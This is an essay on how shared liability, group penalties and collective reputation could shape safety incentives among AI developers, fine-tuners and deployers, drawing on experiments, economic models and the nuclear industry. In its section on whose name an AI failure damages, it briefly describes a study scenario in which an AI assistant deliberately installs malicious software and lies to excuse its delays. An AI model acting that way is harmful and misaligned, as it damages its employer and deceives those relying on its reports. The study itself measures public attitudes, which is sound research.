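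Groups that wanted the penalty may have been more cooperative to begin with. But one member's decision, chosen at random, determined whether the group faced the penalty, so groups with equal support for it can be compared with and without it. When two of the four members were in favour, 76 percent contributed if the draw imposed the penalty and 43 percent if it did not. With three in favour, the figures were 92 and 56 percent.

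In groups with only one member in favour, the penalty raised contributions from 44 to 55 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Average earnings in these groups were 33.8 tokens per round with the penalty and 37.8 without it, probably because the groups so often missed the target. In Chen and colleagues' model, too, a collective fine mostly makes people poorer below a critical share, which their formula puts at 0.79 for this game. Unlike the players in the model, those in the experiment kept the same partners for 50 rounds and could learn to trust them.

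Liability law resembles the successful version in that firms know the rule in advance and it doesn't depend on their willingness to punish anyone, but firms do not vote on the law. Duell and colleagues did not test an automatic group penalty imposed by an outsider, so their result could be due to the certainty of the penalty, the members' part in choosing it, or both.

Firms could agree to such a penalty by contract. Before launching the chatbot, the developer, the fine-tuner and the pharmacy could each deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if an independent test found too many unsafe answers. This would resemble the scheme Border describes, in which team members are paid only if the team reaches its target. The players in the experiment always knew their group's exact total, so the firms would need an accurate test rather than a count of accidents, which would be a much poorer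 signal.

Duell and colleagues found that when reports about individual members were more accurate, members punishing one another was enough to solve the free-rider problem. So firms have less need for a group penalty when they can see one another's work more clearly.

Companies may also behave differently from individual students. *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) compared individuals with teams of three who discussed each decision. Punishment had only modest effects in both. The teams' conversations showed that they punished mainly out of emotion over low contributions and retaliated mainly out of emotion over being punished. Discussing a decision evidently doesn't make people coolly strategic, although a company's lawyers may be more detached than a team of students.

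The group penalties in these experiments were also fixed sums, whereas damages depend on the harm. Garcia, Jacob and Lambert's pollution experiment is closer to liability law in this respect. In that experiment, joint liability did better only when both firms could pay.

### Group size when nobody is fined

Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, varied group size in a public goods game without penalties. They assigned 364 students to fixed groups of two, three, four or eight for ten rounds. After each round, players saw what each member of their group had given. When each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to every member, groups of eight contributed 23 percent of their tokens and groups of four contributed 11 percent. When each contributed token returned 0.75, groups of every size started at about 75 percent, but contributions fell faster in larger groups.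 At this higher return, pairs contributed the most over the ten rounds and groups of eight the least.

A possible reason for the first result is that a contribution does more good in a larger group. At a return of 0.3, a token is worth 1.2 to a group of four and 2.4 to a group of eight, which matters to players who care about the others. But a larger group is also more likely to include somebody who never contributes, and others may then stop too. If one person in ten never contributes, 27 percent of groups of three and 57 percent of groups of eight include at least one.

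An experiment resembles a shared damages bill more closely if a token's total return to the group stays constant as the group grows, because each extra firm sharing a bill shrinks the others' shares. For example, the total return is 3 whether four players each get back 0.75 from a token or ten players each get back 0.3. Earlier experiments by Isaac and Walker (1988), Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) and Carpenter (2007), which Nosenzo and colleagues summarise, include pairs of groups that match in this way.

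| Experiment | Total return on a token | Smaller group's contributions | Larger group's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 3 | 50% (four members) | 29% (ten members) |
| Isaac, Walker and Williams | 3 | 43% (four members) | 26% (ten members) |
| Carpenter | 3.75 | 50% (five members) | 54% (ten members) |

In the first two experiments, contributions fell by about two-fifths as groups grew from four to ten. This supports the prediction that splitting a fixed benefit among more people weakens cooperation, though players gave far more than selfish players would have. Contributions did not fall in Carpenter's experiment. One possible reason is that players could punish one another, which was the subject of the paper. Chen and colleagues cite it for the view that punishment helps cooperation especially in large groups. But Carpenter also formed new groups every round, and the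 experiment produced only 13 independent observations, so it would be risky to conclude that firms can make up for the weaker incentive of paying a smaller share of the damages by policing one another.

### Borrowers released from group liability

Giné and Karlan tested group liability with real debts in the Philippines, and default did not rise when the bank released randomly selected groups from shared liability. The groups kept holding weekly meetings, so members could still see who was keeping up with payments. They had also formed under group liability, when members had a reason to choose reliable partners. To address this effect on the choice of partners, Giné and Karlan ran another trial in which the bank assigned whole villages to group or individual liability from the start. Default again did not differ. The high recovery rates of lenders like the Grameen Bank may therefore depend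 less on the shared guarantee than on regular meetings and the prospect of another loan.

If so, AI firms might gain more from having to share test results than from having to pay damages for one another. A developer that had to show its drug-interaction tests to the fine-tuner and the pharmacy would find it harder to hide a known weakness, and its partners could respond before a patient was hurt. This view is consistent with the American studies in which accidental deaths did not rise after states limited joint liability.

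Monitoring is easier in lending than in AI safety, however, because a missed payment is obvious on the day it is due, while a skipped safety test may stay hidden until someone sues. A bank can also set its interest rate to cover expected defaults, but a patient cannot charge the pharmacy for the risk that its fine-tuner will go bankrupt.

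## When customers judge firms by their group's reputation

Customers can penalise a whole group of firms without any law requiring it. If news of the patient's internal bleed spread, people might stop using every pharmacy's chatbot, including those that had been properly tested. A group reputation is the opinion that outsiders form of a member from its group's record, because they cannot see enough of the member's own. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993; journal version 1996) points out that outsiders must still see something of each member. Otherwise, no member would have a reason to protect the group's name. But if outsiders saw everything about each member, the group's record would not matter.

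A loss of reputation resembles Chen and colleagues' collective fine more than joint and several liability does. No court first decides who was at fault, so careful firms lose customers along with careless ones. The loss can also exceed the damages. If the patient's damages are 100 and the news costs each of 100 pharmacies 5 in profit, the pharmacies lose 500 in total. The careful pharmacies have no right of contribution against the careless one. But a start-up that could never pay the damages may still have future sales to lose.

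### How one bad year can last

Tirole's main example is corruption, but the model applies to any buyers who know their suppliers' records imperfectly. Suppose pharmacies buy chatbots from many small AI firms. A fifth of the firms are always careful, a fifth are always careless, and the rest, the opportunists, are careful only when it pays. Every year a fifth of each kind leave the market, and new firms of the same kind replace them. If a supplier has been careless, a pharmacy has a 50 percent chance of finding out. It cannot tell how long a supplier has been in business.

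The pharmacy lets a chatbot answer medical questions only if a firm with no known lapses is at least 75 percent likely to be careful. Otherwise it limits the chatbot to questions about opening hours and stock. The medical contract is worth 10 a year more to the supplier than the limited one, and carelessness saves the supplier 3 a year. Firms value income next year at 76 percent of the same income this year, because of interest and the chance of leaving the market.

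If the opportunists are careful, a firm with no known lapses is 87 percent likely to be careful, so it gets the medical contract. Carelessness would save an opportunist 3 now but cost it an expected 3.8 next year, so it stays careful. If the opportunists are careless, a firm with no known lapses is only 29 percent likely to be careful. Pharmacies then restrict every chatbot, and because a clean record earns nothing, carelessness is more profitable. Either situation can last indefinitely.

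Now suppose carelessness is unusually profitable for one year and every opportunist becomes careless. They have no reason to reform afterwards, because in this version of the model a pharmacy is no more likely to find out about a firm with ten lapses than a firm with one. New firms start with clean records, but pharmacies cannot distinguish them from old firms with undiscovered lapses. Even if every new opportunist were careful, a firm with no known lapses would be only 47 percent likely to be careful in the first year, and the figure would not pass 75 percent until the sixth.

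A newcomer that is careless for those five years saves 9.3 in present value. The trust it gives up afterwards is worth at most 5.3, so it chooses to be careless. The next year's newcomers face the same wait and make the same choice. Trust never returns, even after all the firms that caused the original problem have gone. A one-year crackdown would not restore trust, because firms would become careless again as soon as it ended.

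Tirole presents this as an example and does not claim that reputations always fall more easily than they recover. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) adds random shocks to the model and also finds that a group's behaviour tends to persist.

Tirole also considers a company whose customers never learn which employee made a faulty product. The customers judge the company by its reputation, and the company dismisses employees it catches doing careless work. Employees take care to keep a job at a well-regarded company, but a job at a badly regarded one may not be worth keeping. An AI developer whose name appears on its customers' products could protect its reputation by cutting off careless deployers. This threat would weaken if the developer's name lost its value, because deployers would have less to lose.

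### The number of firms that share a name

Tirole does not examine group size. Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, do, for products such as apples that buyers can trace to a region but not to a grower. Each of N firms chooses its quality q. The price depends on the group's reputation R, which gradually moves toward the firms' average quality. In the long run, each firm chooses the quality at which

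p′(R) = (1 + rN/s) · c′(q).

Here p′(R) is what a slightly better reputation adds to the price, c′(q) is what slightly better quality costs, r is the interest rate and s is how fast customers learn. Quality falls as N grows, because each firm pays the full cost of its own improvement but shares the benefit to the group's reputation with more firms.

This formula assumes that when the group's reputation falls, the other firms lower their quality by the same amount. That makes neglect more costly for the firm that starts it. Winfree and McCluskey also consider a firm that cheats while the others maintain their quality. In that case, N(1 + r/s) replaces the bracket. The table compares the two cases for an interest rate of 5 percent and a learning speed of 0.5, at which customers correct about 40 percent of a mistaken opinion in a year. The price rises linearly with reputation, and the cost rises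 with the square of quality. The figures are percentages of the quality a single firm would choose if customers noticed it at once.

| Firms sharing the name | Firm's quality if the others follow the group's reputation | Firm's quality if the others keep theirs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 3 | 77% | 30% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 9% | 1% |

Quality falls with group size in both cases, but how fast depends heavily on what firms expect of one another. The right-hand column seems more realistic for 100 pharmacies, because the others would hardly notice a change in one pharmacy's chatbot.

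Customers judged Washington State's apple growers by their shared reputation because the "Washington Apple" sticker showed only where an apple came from. The grading system rewarded colour, shape and size but mostly ignored taste. A study of prices from 1996 to 1999 found that the state's apples had a good but declining reputation. The industry persuaded legislators to ban most sales of the previous year's crop after 1 October. A packing company sued, and a county judge ruled in the company's favour in 2002.

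Winfree and McCluskey favour a minimum quality standard, which can leave every firm in the group better off. Firms could instead threaten to punish a fall in the group's reputation by lowering their own quality for a while. That is harder to organise in a large group, and it would damage the punishing firms' own reputation long after the punishment ended.

*The Economics of Collective Brands* finds that when a brand can monitor its members perfectly and expel those that don't invest in quality, the incentive to invest rises with the number of members, because a bigger brand's reputation is worth more. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers is in a somewhat similar position, though its monitoring is far from perfect.

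Pooling reputations can help even when firms don't police one another. *Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) studies markets where buyers learn only good news, such as an award. A firm that everyone already believes to be good gains little from an award, so it makes less effort. If buyers lump it together with weaker firms, it has more to gain from standing out. The best firms would still rather leave the group, so it tends to break up unless members pay one another to stay. Accidents are bad news, so Tirole's model fits them better, but a certificate for passing a safety test would work more like an award.

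Fleckinger and colleagues also describe a model by Nocke and Strausz in which one global firm works with many local ones. If customers judge all the products together, the local firms free-ride on the shared reputation, but customers learn more about the global firm. For example, if chatbots from 100 pharmacies all gave bad advice about painkillers, customers would have good reason to suspect the developer.

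### Group scores in models and experiments

*Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions* (Nax, Perc and colleagues, 2015) models a public goods game in which players carry a score from one round to the next and are grouped with others who have similar scores. If the score reflects a player's own contributions, cooperators end up in the same groups and take over. If it reflects only the contributions of the player's last group, cooperators always die out. A defector among four cooperators earns more than they do and leaves with the same good score, which gets it into another good group.

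A small amount of individual information can be enough to prevent this. In a model by Nax and colleagues, a player's score reflects its own record with probability p and its group's record otherwise. Cooperation needs p to be at least 2/n, where n is the size of the whole population. The size of each group makes no difference as long as there are enough groups. The minimum is about 0.13 percent for 1,500 players but 20 percent for ten, and the actual requirement can be higher. In a small population, defectors may take over before cooperators find one another. Customers would therefore need much more individual information about the few companies that train leading AI models than about thousands of deployers.

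*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) shows how mistaken judgments spread. Players meet in pairs, and one can give up c so that the other gains a larger benefit b. Players know the personal reputations of members of their own group but judge each outsider by the reputation of the outsider's group. Cooperation within and between groups can last if b times the share of meetings inside the group exceeds c, because members who treat outsiders badly lose their own group's help. The model assumes infinitely large groups, so it has no bearing on the effects of group size.

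Suppose observers misjudge a group 1 percent of the time. If they excuse groups for refusing to help a group in bad standing, 99 percent of groups are in good standing at any time. If they penalize every refusal, one mistake leads to another, and half of all groups end up in bad standing, however rare the original mistakes are. By this logic, a fine-tuner should not lose its good standing for refusing to work with a developer in bad standing.

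Laboratory evidence supports Winfree and McCluskey on group size. In the experiment Huck and Lünser (2010) report in *Group reputations*, sellers could exploit buyers who trusted them, and in some markets sellers could build a reputation only as a group. Small groups succeeded, although each seller received only part of the benefit of behaving well. Trust broke down in larger groups.

Kimbrough and Rubin (2015), in *Sustaining Group Reputation*, ran an experiment in which participants repeatedly met new partners and knew only which group each partner came from. When members of a group shared information about their transactions, good behaviour raised the gains from later exchanges and bad behaviour lowered them, much as in Tirole's model. The threat of punishment by other members was enough by itself to discourage bad behaviour.

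### Whose name an AI failure damages

Customers would probably blame the firm they can name, so patients would blame the pharmacy and the pharmacy would blame the fine-tuner. If the developer's name appeared on the screen beside the pharmacy's, patients could judge the chatbot by both firms' reputations. Similarly, in *Collective Reputation and Quality in Online Platforms*, Winfree and McCluskey (2020) model online shoppers who consider both the platform's reputation and the seller's.

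There is little evidence about actual AI accidents. Researchers have studied people's opinions of AI after invented misconduct and investors' reactions to other AI news, but they don't seem to have studied how an accident with one company's product affects its rivals' sales or share prices.

The opinion studies suggest that blame spreads easily from one member to the whole group. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had about 700 Americans read about a chatbot or human assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work to excuse its delays. Readers then thought worse of that kind of assistant in general. A second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs or all humans. The AI's misconduct still made people think worse of all AIs, but the human's did not affect their view of all humans.

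Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others on mistakes in government welfare decisions. In these experiments, an AI's failure affected opinions of other AIs more than a person's failure affected opinions of other people. These studies measured attitudes toward invented cases, and a customer who thinks slightly worse of all chatbots may still keep using one.

Investors seem to distinguish more between companies. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, examined share prices in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Companies with low scores for environmental, social and governance practices did 4 percentage points worse than those with high scores, after allowing for how much AI might raise their productivity. The gap came mainly from social practices, especially data privacy and security.

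Similarly, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found that around an AI news event in February 2026, trading rose almost as much in a comparison group as among service vendors, but prices fell most for the firms whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles, found that investors price some types of AI risk differently from others. These findings are evidence against the idea that investors treat all AI companies alike, although none of the news was about a product that hurt someone. Consumers know less about each company than investors do, so group reputation probably matters more for a pharmacy's chatbot than for a developer's share price.

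Large customers can also single out one developer. Fortune (2026) reports that the US Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use. It planned to use several AI providers, so the industry did not lose the business. But the dispute was about policy, and an accident that raised doubts about every model might have a different effect.

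A rival's accident could help or hurt a company. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes a study of American breweries in which the number of breweries in a state rose when a neighbouring state banned alcohol but fell when too many neighbours did. One AI developer's accident might likewise send customers to its competitors, while a series of accidents might turn customers away from AI altogether.

Measuring this spillover would take care. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one AI company can move the index analysts compare it with. If an accident cut a developer's share price by 10 percent and its rivals' by 4 percent, a comparison with an index of those rivals would show a 6 percent fall for the developer and miss the rivals' losses.

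### Traceable models and incident records

Even partial information about who made a product can improve incentives. *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality* (McQuade, Salant and Winfree, 2009) finds that quality, profits and welfare all rise if buyers can see a product's country of origin, though countries with more exporters still sell lower-quality goods. A label naming the developer of a chatbot's underlying model would similarly divide chatbots into smaller groups by developer.

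Published incident records could do more to restore trust. In the earlier example, one bad year ruined trust permanently when pharmacies had a 50 percent chance of discovering a supplier's past lapses. If a public record raised that chance to 90 percent, pharmacies could trust firms with clean records again the next year, because most careless firms would have lapses on record.

The record would also need to show how long each firm had been in business. If pharmacies expected every opportunist to be careless, a firm with no lapses would be only 56 percent likely to be careful, even with perfect records, because it might be new. If pharmacies could see that a firm had gone a full year without a lapse, they would know it had been careful, and newcomers would have a reason to earn the same trust. For chatbots, the amount of use matters too. A chatbot with 20 incidents in 10 million answers has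 a much better record than one with two incidents in 100,000.

A register that relied on firms' own reports would make honest firms look worse than secretive ones. Wolong's administrators avoided a similar problem by sparing households that reported illegal loggers. A regulator could be lenient with firms that reported incidents promptly and penalise those that concealed them, but it would need another source of information, such as patients or hospitals, to detect concealment.

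The register would also have to name the right firm. If it listed the unsafe medical model UltraMedical under the name of its base model, Llama, then Meta and every other firm using Llama would share the blame for one fine-tuner's work. If it listed only the pharmacy, a flaw in the developer's model could cause the same accident under another brand. Naming the developer, the fine-tuner, the deployer and the model version would solve most of these problems. But if an accident resulted from how the firms' work combined, customers would still have little basis for blaming one more than the others.

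## Making frontier AI firms pay for one another's disasters

Under existing law, a careful AI developer owes nothing when a rival's model causes a disaster. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier firm causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier firms should have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and models it on state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies pay a bankrupt insurer's claims.

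Suppose five labs can each pay $100 billion, and one of them causes damages of $200 billion. Today the victims would recover half. Under the proposal, the other four labs would add $25 billion each if all were equally risky.

Unlike firms that are jointly and severally liable, the other firms that would pay under Friedman's proposal had no part in the harm, and they have no contract with the lab that caused it. A lab can't choose its competitors the way a developer can refuse to supply a poor deployer. The proposal is therefore closer to fining every member, as in Chen and colleagues' model, except that the firm at fault pays first.

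Like Levinson, Friedman expects group members to police one another, partly because labs can act faster than regulators. Such policing depends on whether labs can see a rival's lapses and gain more by stopping them than by copying them.

### When the rivals start to pay

Shared liability could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the firm at fault has paid all it can. In the example, that firm loses its $100 billion with or without the rule, so its incentive to avoid a disaster stays the same. If rivals started paying once damages passed $50 billion, the firm would lose only half as much.

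Friedman still sees a case for a lower trigger. A bankrupt lab might have been close to a breakthrough in safety, and a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor could buy its assets. The trigger could be a fixed sum, a percentage of what the firm can pay, or a decision by a public authority. The law could limit the moral hazard by treating the rivals' payments as loans and restricting the borrower's access to government grants. Loans would restore much of the lab's incentive to take care if it expected to survive and repay them. Leaving the decision to an authority seems riskier, because every lab would then have a reason to look indispensable.

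Friedman points out that existing law creates moral hazard too, since victims bear any losses a bankrupt firm cannot cover. Shifting those losses to rivals would at least place them on companies that understand the technology and have a reason to object to recklessness, though their objections would help only if the reckless lab had a reason to listen.

### What the riskiness formula would reward

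Friedman suggests estimating a firm's riskiness from its computing power, its revenue from AI and its models' parameter count (how many adjustable numbers they contain). A firm could then reduce its share by becoming less risky. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses broadly similar formulas to set each bank's payments.

Suppose the four paying labs each have a risk score of 10. If one used less computing power and its score fell to 8, it would owe 8/38 of the $100 billion excess, or $21.1 billion instead of $25 billion. If it instead halved its chance of causing a disaster by testing its models better, it would still owe $25 billion. Tests also use computing power, so more testing could raise its share unless the formula excluded the computing power used for tests.

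Such a formula would reward a lab for being smaller, which may limit the harm it can do, but would do little to reward it for being careful. It could also go out of date. Friedman warns that rules with a fixed parameter threshold may miss smaller models that become dangerous, and a formula that counts parameters could miss them too.

Inspection results would measure care better, but they are expensive to collect. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security, so insurers could price risk without doing much to reduce it.

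### How much damage the labs could cover

For scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The next table uses the five labs with $100 billion each.

| Damages | Share that one lab could pay | Share that all five could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | 80% | 100% |
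| $500 billion | 20% | 100% |
| $16 trillion | 0.6% | 3.1% |

If the labs are equally rich, making them pay for one another's disasters multiplies the money available to victims by the number of labs. This makes a large difference to victims of a disaster that causes $100 billion to $500 billion in damage, but very little difference to victims of a pandemic. In the worst cases, there might be no working court to award damages.

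News of an AI disaster could also cut the value of every AI company, leaving the labs with less money to pay for the damage. A $500 billion disaster would bankrupt all five labs, however careful four of them had been. A lab that expects this has a strong reason to prevent its rivals' disasters but less reason to set aside money for its share.

Outside investors could provide some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which a developer would issue through a separate legal entity. The entity would hold investors' money as collateral while the developer paid them regular interest, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the collateral could pay for the losses. Friedman's rule would work alongside these bonds, but rivals would start paying at a higher level of damages.

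### What the labs would gain from inspections

Suppose each of the five labs has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a $200 billion disaster. A joint inspection programme would halve that risk for all of them and cost $400 million a year, or $80 million per lab. The programme would be worth the cost because it would prevent expected damage of $500 million a year.

Without shared liability, the programme would save each lab $50 million a year in expected payments for its own disasters, which is less than its $80 million contribution. With shared liability, each lab would save another $50 million on its rivals' disasters, so all five would gain by joining. None would pay the $400 million alone, so second-order free-riding is still a problem, but five labs can negotiate an agreement more easily than 500 could.

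Inspectors would need access that labs do not now give one another. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the labs' safety practices, tests and internal controls as highly opaque. Companies may also use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before release, during which customers and rivals cannot test them.

Independent auditors could help here, as they could in a supply chain. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. Ramakrishnan considers tort liability inadequate and in some respects perverse for frontier AI. Friedman's rule also depends on tort liability, because rivals owe nothing unless a court first holds the responsible lab liable.

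The labs would also need a way to put pressure on a careless member. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman suggests that the labs could set up a mutual to insure one another for their own protection, as many of the largest American law firms do. The mutual could offer basic cover to labs that met minimum standards and more cover to those that did further safety work. It would also give the labs a threat they otherwise lack, since a lab without cover would have to bear its share of any disaster alone.

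### Labs that copy a careless rival

A lab that discovers a rival's lapse could also respond by cutting corners itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this choice by having 338 participants play in pairs as competing technology companies.

In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. Two safe companies earned 1 each and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted nine rounds on average, but players did not know when it would end. The leader at the end won 100, or both got 50 if they were level. A winner could still lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of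 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The following table gives a player's expected total earnings if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe, with a safe rival | Safe, with an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher risks, a player does better to match a rival that is always safe or always unsafe. A player can also gain by being unsafe in just one round. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a single unsafe round puts the player half a step ahead of a safe rival at a 10 percent risk of a setback, and raises its expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

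Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often participants chose unsafe development. Their rivals' choices mattered more. When the race was level, players who had just chosen safe development had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if their rival had just chosen it. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but that result was statistically significant only in estimates that accounted for each player's first choice. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found no effect, so they need confirmation.

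The experiment had no shared liability. Suppose each player also had to pay when its rival suffered a setback. If the rival was always unsafe, the player would be equally likely to owe this payment whether it was safe or unsafe, so the player would still earn more by being unsafe. The rule would mainly give a lab a reason to change its rival's behaviour, with hardly any new reason to change its own. Fernández Domingos and Han list liability among the measures future experiments should test.

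More competitors can make a small lead more valuable. If all the companies tie, they split a prize of 100, so edging ahead raises a company's prize from 50 to 100 in a race between two and from 20 to 100 in a race between five. More competitors can also make safety harder to afford. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the game in which the companies share a market worth 4 per round and safe development costs each of them 1. Two safe companies then earn 1 each per round, four break even and five lose 0.2 each.

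Pham and colleagues had AI models play this game in groups of three to five. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed from model to model. This is weak evidence about how companies would behave, because even models that recalled the rules well could make mistakes in tracking the race or calculating their expected earnings.

A safe lab might do better by punishing a careless rival than by copying it. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a punishment that slows down both the punisher and its rival, such as reporting the rival's misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it. In the model, if unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the final prize is large, unsafe labs take over when their risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, although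 everyone would do better if all labs were safe.

If punishment slows both labs by 0.4, the safe lab drops from a speed of 1 to 0.6 and the unsafe one from 1.5 to 1.1, so the unsafe lab stays ahead. If it slows both by at least 1.5, neither can finish, and safe labs that punish have the advantage throughout that range of risks. A severe sanction can also prevent fast development that would have been worth the risk. In this model, that happens when the risk is below 33 percent, but the model counts only the developers' own losses. Including harm to the public would lower that threshold.

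Han and colleagues also found that safe labs can help one another go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, and that rewarding safe labs this way avoids the problem of over-regulation. Friedman expects shared liability to encourage labs to develop and share tools for keeping AI systems under control. These tools are hard to sell at a profit because others can copy them, but a lab that might have to pay for its rivals' disasters would gain whenever a rival used one. Sharing tools seems more promising than punishment, since a lab can do it without first catching a wrongdoer.

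### How nuclear operators pay for one another

American nuclear power companies already share liability for one another's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what they owe the public, partly to encourage private investment in the industry. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If damages exceed that, the owners of all large reactors must pay a retrospective premium, which is due only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum at about $158 million per reactor.

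With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. If that is not enough, the NRC says, each reactor's owner may owe up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million. Adding the $500 million of insurance brings the total to about $16.3 billion, or 13 percent of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

The Act differs from Friedman's proposal in several ways. Owners owe the same amount per reactor to the second layer, however safe the reactor is and whether or not they caused the accident, although the company at fault also stands to lose an expensive reactor. The other owners start to pay once damages reach a fixed level, even if the company at fault still has money. The cap protects careful companies from bankruptcy but leaves victims of a very large accident without full compensation.

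### What made nuclear power safer

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant operators to inspect other companies' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over 100 interviews, Rees describes INPO as a powerful force for change and credits the industry's self-regulation with surprising success.

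INPO has some of the powers that AI labs would need. At a closed meeting each year, it shows the chief executives a ranking of their companies from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Its ratings also affect the companies' insurance premiums. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

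Slides published by CSIS compare typical nuclear plants in the 1980s with those about 30 years after INPO's founding. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven per plant per year to none, radiation exposure fell by five-sixths, and output rose from 63 to 91 percent of the maximum. The comparison cannot show how much of this improvement was due to INPO rather than to other changes over the same decades.

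It is even less clear that shared liability caused the improvement. Devanney argues that the companies founded INPO because the accident made them realise that the Price-Anderson Act had made them one another's insurers. But on this account, they already shared liability before the accident and had not acted on it. Claims Journal (2010) instead reports that INPO began on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter. The companies may also have acted to protect their shared reputation, fearing that another accident would turn the public against every plant.

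Federal regulators do not clearly deserve the credit either. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) disputes the NRC's claim to have improved safety after Three Mile Island and reports that some high-priority safety issues remained open for nearly 20 years. That criticism is about the NRC, so it doesn't show how well INPO did.

Nuclear companies also had reasons to cooperate that AI labs lack. Most utilities then sold power in separate territories, so a company could let outsiders inspect its plant without losing customers to them. Reliability was also profitable, because a plant running at 91 percent of capacity sells 44 percent more electricity than one at 63 percent. An AI lab that delays a model for more tests, by contrast, may lose sales to a faster rival.

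Even in the nuclear industry, many people want peer inspections to supplement public ones. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Bill Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission on the disaster, said the commission might recommend a body like INPO for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, opposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with plants' assessments of themselves. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with a habit of overlooking uncomfortable facts. Labs that inspected one another could develop a similar habit if each hoped for a lenient inspection in return.

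### Antitrust limits on cooperation between labs

The cooperation Friedman hopes for could bring the labs into conflict with antitrust law. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and work on safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI.

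*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want an injunction and triple damages. Their complaint contains no leaked documents and relies on public statements and press reports.

Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The complaint uses both statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. A lab that asks whether a joint safety project is legal could therefore create evidence against itself.

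The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, but they object to firms that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Shared residual liability would give the labs another reason for collective restraint. If jointly delaying new models halved the risk of disaster in the earlier example, it would save the five labs $500 million a year in expected payments, as the inspections would. The labs might also gain from weaker competition, and a court would struggle to tell which gain motivated them.

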